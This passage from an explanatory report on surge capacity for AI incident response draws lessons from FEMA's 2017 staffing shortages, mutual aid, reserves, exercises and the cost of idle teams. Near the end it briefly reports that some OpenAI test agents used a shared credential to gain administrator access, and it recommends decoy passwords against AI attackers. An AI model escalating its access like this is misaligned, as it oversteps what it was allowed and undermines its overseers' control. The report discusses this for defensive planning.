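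Available staff also declined 30% of requests to deploy for Harvey, 43% for Irma and 48% for Maria. Officials blamed exhaustion from the earlier storms and harsh conditions in Puerto Rico. Some on-call workers had no guarantee of getting their ordinary jobs back.

FEMA did find more people in 2017, by borrowing thousands of volunteers from other federal agencies and hiring 4,095 local residents between August and November. At the peak it had 14,684 people in the field, compared with about 5,000 at the peak of 2016. But many were doing unfamiliar work. GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) found that 54% of the staff deployed in October 2017 didn't hold FEMA's "Qualified" title for their roles.

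GAO ran 14 focus groups with staff who used the qualification system, and people in every group described "qualified" colleagues who couldn't do the job. Managers in one office had 20 such colleagues who couldn't perform basic tasks, such as getting into the programme's information system. Focus groups can't show how common this was across the agency, but the 54% figure probably understates the shortage of skill.

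The shortage affected later disasters. FEMA was slow to send staff to the California wildfires because most of them were still working on the hurricanes, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018). The following June, at the start of the next hurricane season, 33% of the disaster workforce was available, down from 56% a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *FEMA Staffing Stretched Thin as Hurricane Season Gets Underway* (2018). Only 13% of the specialists who direct money for rebuilding were available. The shortage returned in 2024, when two hurricanes hit the southeast less than two weeks apart. GAO found that 4% of the workforce was available that November.

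The staff shortage explains only part of the slow response in Puerto Rico. The island is far from the mainland, and the storm had destroyed much of its power and communications infrastructure. GAO doesn't estimate how much harm the shortage caused by itself.

Most people responding to AI failures could work remotely, so unlike FEMA's responders, they wouldn't need flights or lodging. But an engineer from another company would still need time to learn the affected system, and FEMA's experience suggests that a crisis is a poor time to learn. FEMA expects trainees to take up to four years to complete the tasks for a qualification.

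### When mutual aid works

Mutual aid is an agreement to lend staff to a partner in trouble. It works well when the trouble is local, because the lenders aren't dealing with emergencies of their own.

Suppose ten response firms have 20 teams each and normally keep 18 busy. If one firm has a surge and needs 30 teams, it is ten short, and the other nine can cover this because they have 18 spare teams between them. If two firms have surges, they are 20 teams short and the other eight can lend only 16. If all ten have surges, they are 100 teams short and nobody can lend any. A firm that lends all its spare teams also has none left for its own new incidents, which then have to wait.

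Mutual aid, like a bigger team, therefore protects much better against independent failures than against failures with a common cause. Subcontractors had nobody to spare in October 2026, and GAO found that debris-removal companies were in short supply after the 2017 disasters because several regions needed them at once.

The most useful help comes from organisations whose own workload doesn't rise in the same emergency. In 2017 FEMA gave other federal agencies 1,515 assignments, costing more than $7.8 billion, according to the appendices to GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018). The Defense Department and the Army Corps of Engineers did much of this work. The Corps cleared debris after the California fires because neither the state nor the counties could do it immediately.

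For AI incidents, the equivalent may be a developer's own researchers, who know the models, already have access, and can postpone their usual work. Reassigning them to incident response would slow the development of new models, so managers might resist unless they had agreed beforehand.

### Reserves and retainers

The European Union has tried to arrange outside help in advance. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private security firms to be ready to help with serious incidents, mainly at the request of national governments. The reserve has €36 million for three years, or €12 million a year. If an outside responder costs €2,000 a day, that would buy 6,000 days of work a year, equivalent to about 27 people working full-time, or one for each member state.

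This could matter a great deal to a country with few experts of its own, but it is small for a surge across the continent. The firms also have other customers, so the reserve adds capacity only if the contract leads them to keep extra people. If they take consultants off other cases to meet a government's request, the reserve only changes who gets help first. Governments can convert services they haven't used into preparation, such as security testing, so those services aren't wasted.

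A private retainer has the same weakness. Suppose a firm with 100 consultants has 500 clients on retainer. Each client has a 1% chance of an incident in any week, and each incident occupies five consultants for a week. Incidents then occupy 25 consultants in an average week, so the firm can safely promise quick help to everyone. But if a shared fault affects a tenth of the clients at once, they will need 250 consultants. Before paying, a client could ask how many other clients use the same AI model, and how many the firm could help in one week.

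### Practising for several incidents at once

Most organisations that run incident response exercises probably practise one incident at a time. SANS asks security leaders whether they have run an exercise with at least two severe incidents in the same week.

The second incident in an exercise should start while the first is still open and require some of the same people. Organisers could measure how long each decision is delayed and whether anyone else has the authority to make it. They could also block access to the team's usual AI model halfway through. If the team discovers that only one person can revoke certain credentials, it can fix the problem that afternoon.

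Some evidence suggests that exercises help. FEMA and state officials told GAO that relationships built through joint exercises and earlier disasters sped up decisions in Texas, Florida and California in 2017. These are the officials' own impressions. The same agencies still ran short of trained staff. In May 2018 FEMA held a large two-week exercise, which GAO lists among the agency's preparations for the next season. The exercise may have improved FEMA's plans, but it couldn't free the staff who were still working on the previous year's storms.

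### Idle teams or fewer incidents

The most direct protection against a surge is to keep extra teams, but they would have little to do most of the time. In the earlier example, incidents jump to 30 a week in one week out of 20, and 20 teams are not enough. Ten more teams would cover the average bad week. If each team costs $600,000 a year, the extra ten would cost $6 million a year and do about 26 team-weeks of surge work. That is roughly $230,000 per team-week, or 20 times the normal cost.

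The alternative is to reduce the number of incidents or the work per incident. If safer systems prevented a fifth of incidents, and better records cut the work on each remaining incident by a sixth, a week that would have brought 30 incidents would need only 20 teams. In an ordinary week, 18 incidents would become about 14, and utilisation would fall from 90% to 60%. If the improvements cost less than $6 million a year, they would be the better purchase.

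Nobody has measured such savings for AI incidents, but the July attack suggests where to look for them. OpenAI had given many test agents the same credential, which some of them used to gain administrator access in June, and had accidentally given them impossible tasks. Fixing both problems beforehand would have cost far less than the investigation. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had switched them off to measure what the models could do.

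Decoys are another cheap measure. A defender can leave false passwords around a network and raise an alert whenever someone tries one. SANS argues that decoys work particularly well against AI attackers, because an agent that tries everything will soon try a decoy, whereas a careful human might avoid it. Detecting an attack early should leave less to investigate and repair. Investigations would also go faster if companies kept an up-to-date list of what each agent can reach and practised replacing every credential.

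Safer defaults have drawbacks too. OpenAI said the restrictions it introduced after the attack were slowing its research. Safer defaults also work best against failures that somebody has foreseen, so a few spare teams would still be worth having to respond to unexpected kinds of incident, especially if they spend quiet weeks testing backups and checking old cases. And any default that thousands of organisations share can cause many failures at once, as CrowdStrike's security software did in 2024.
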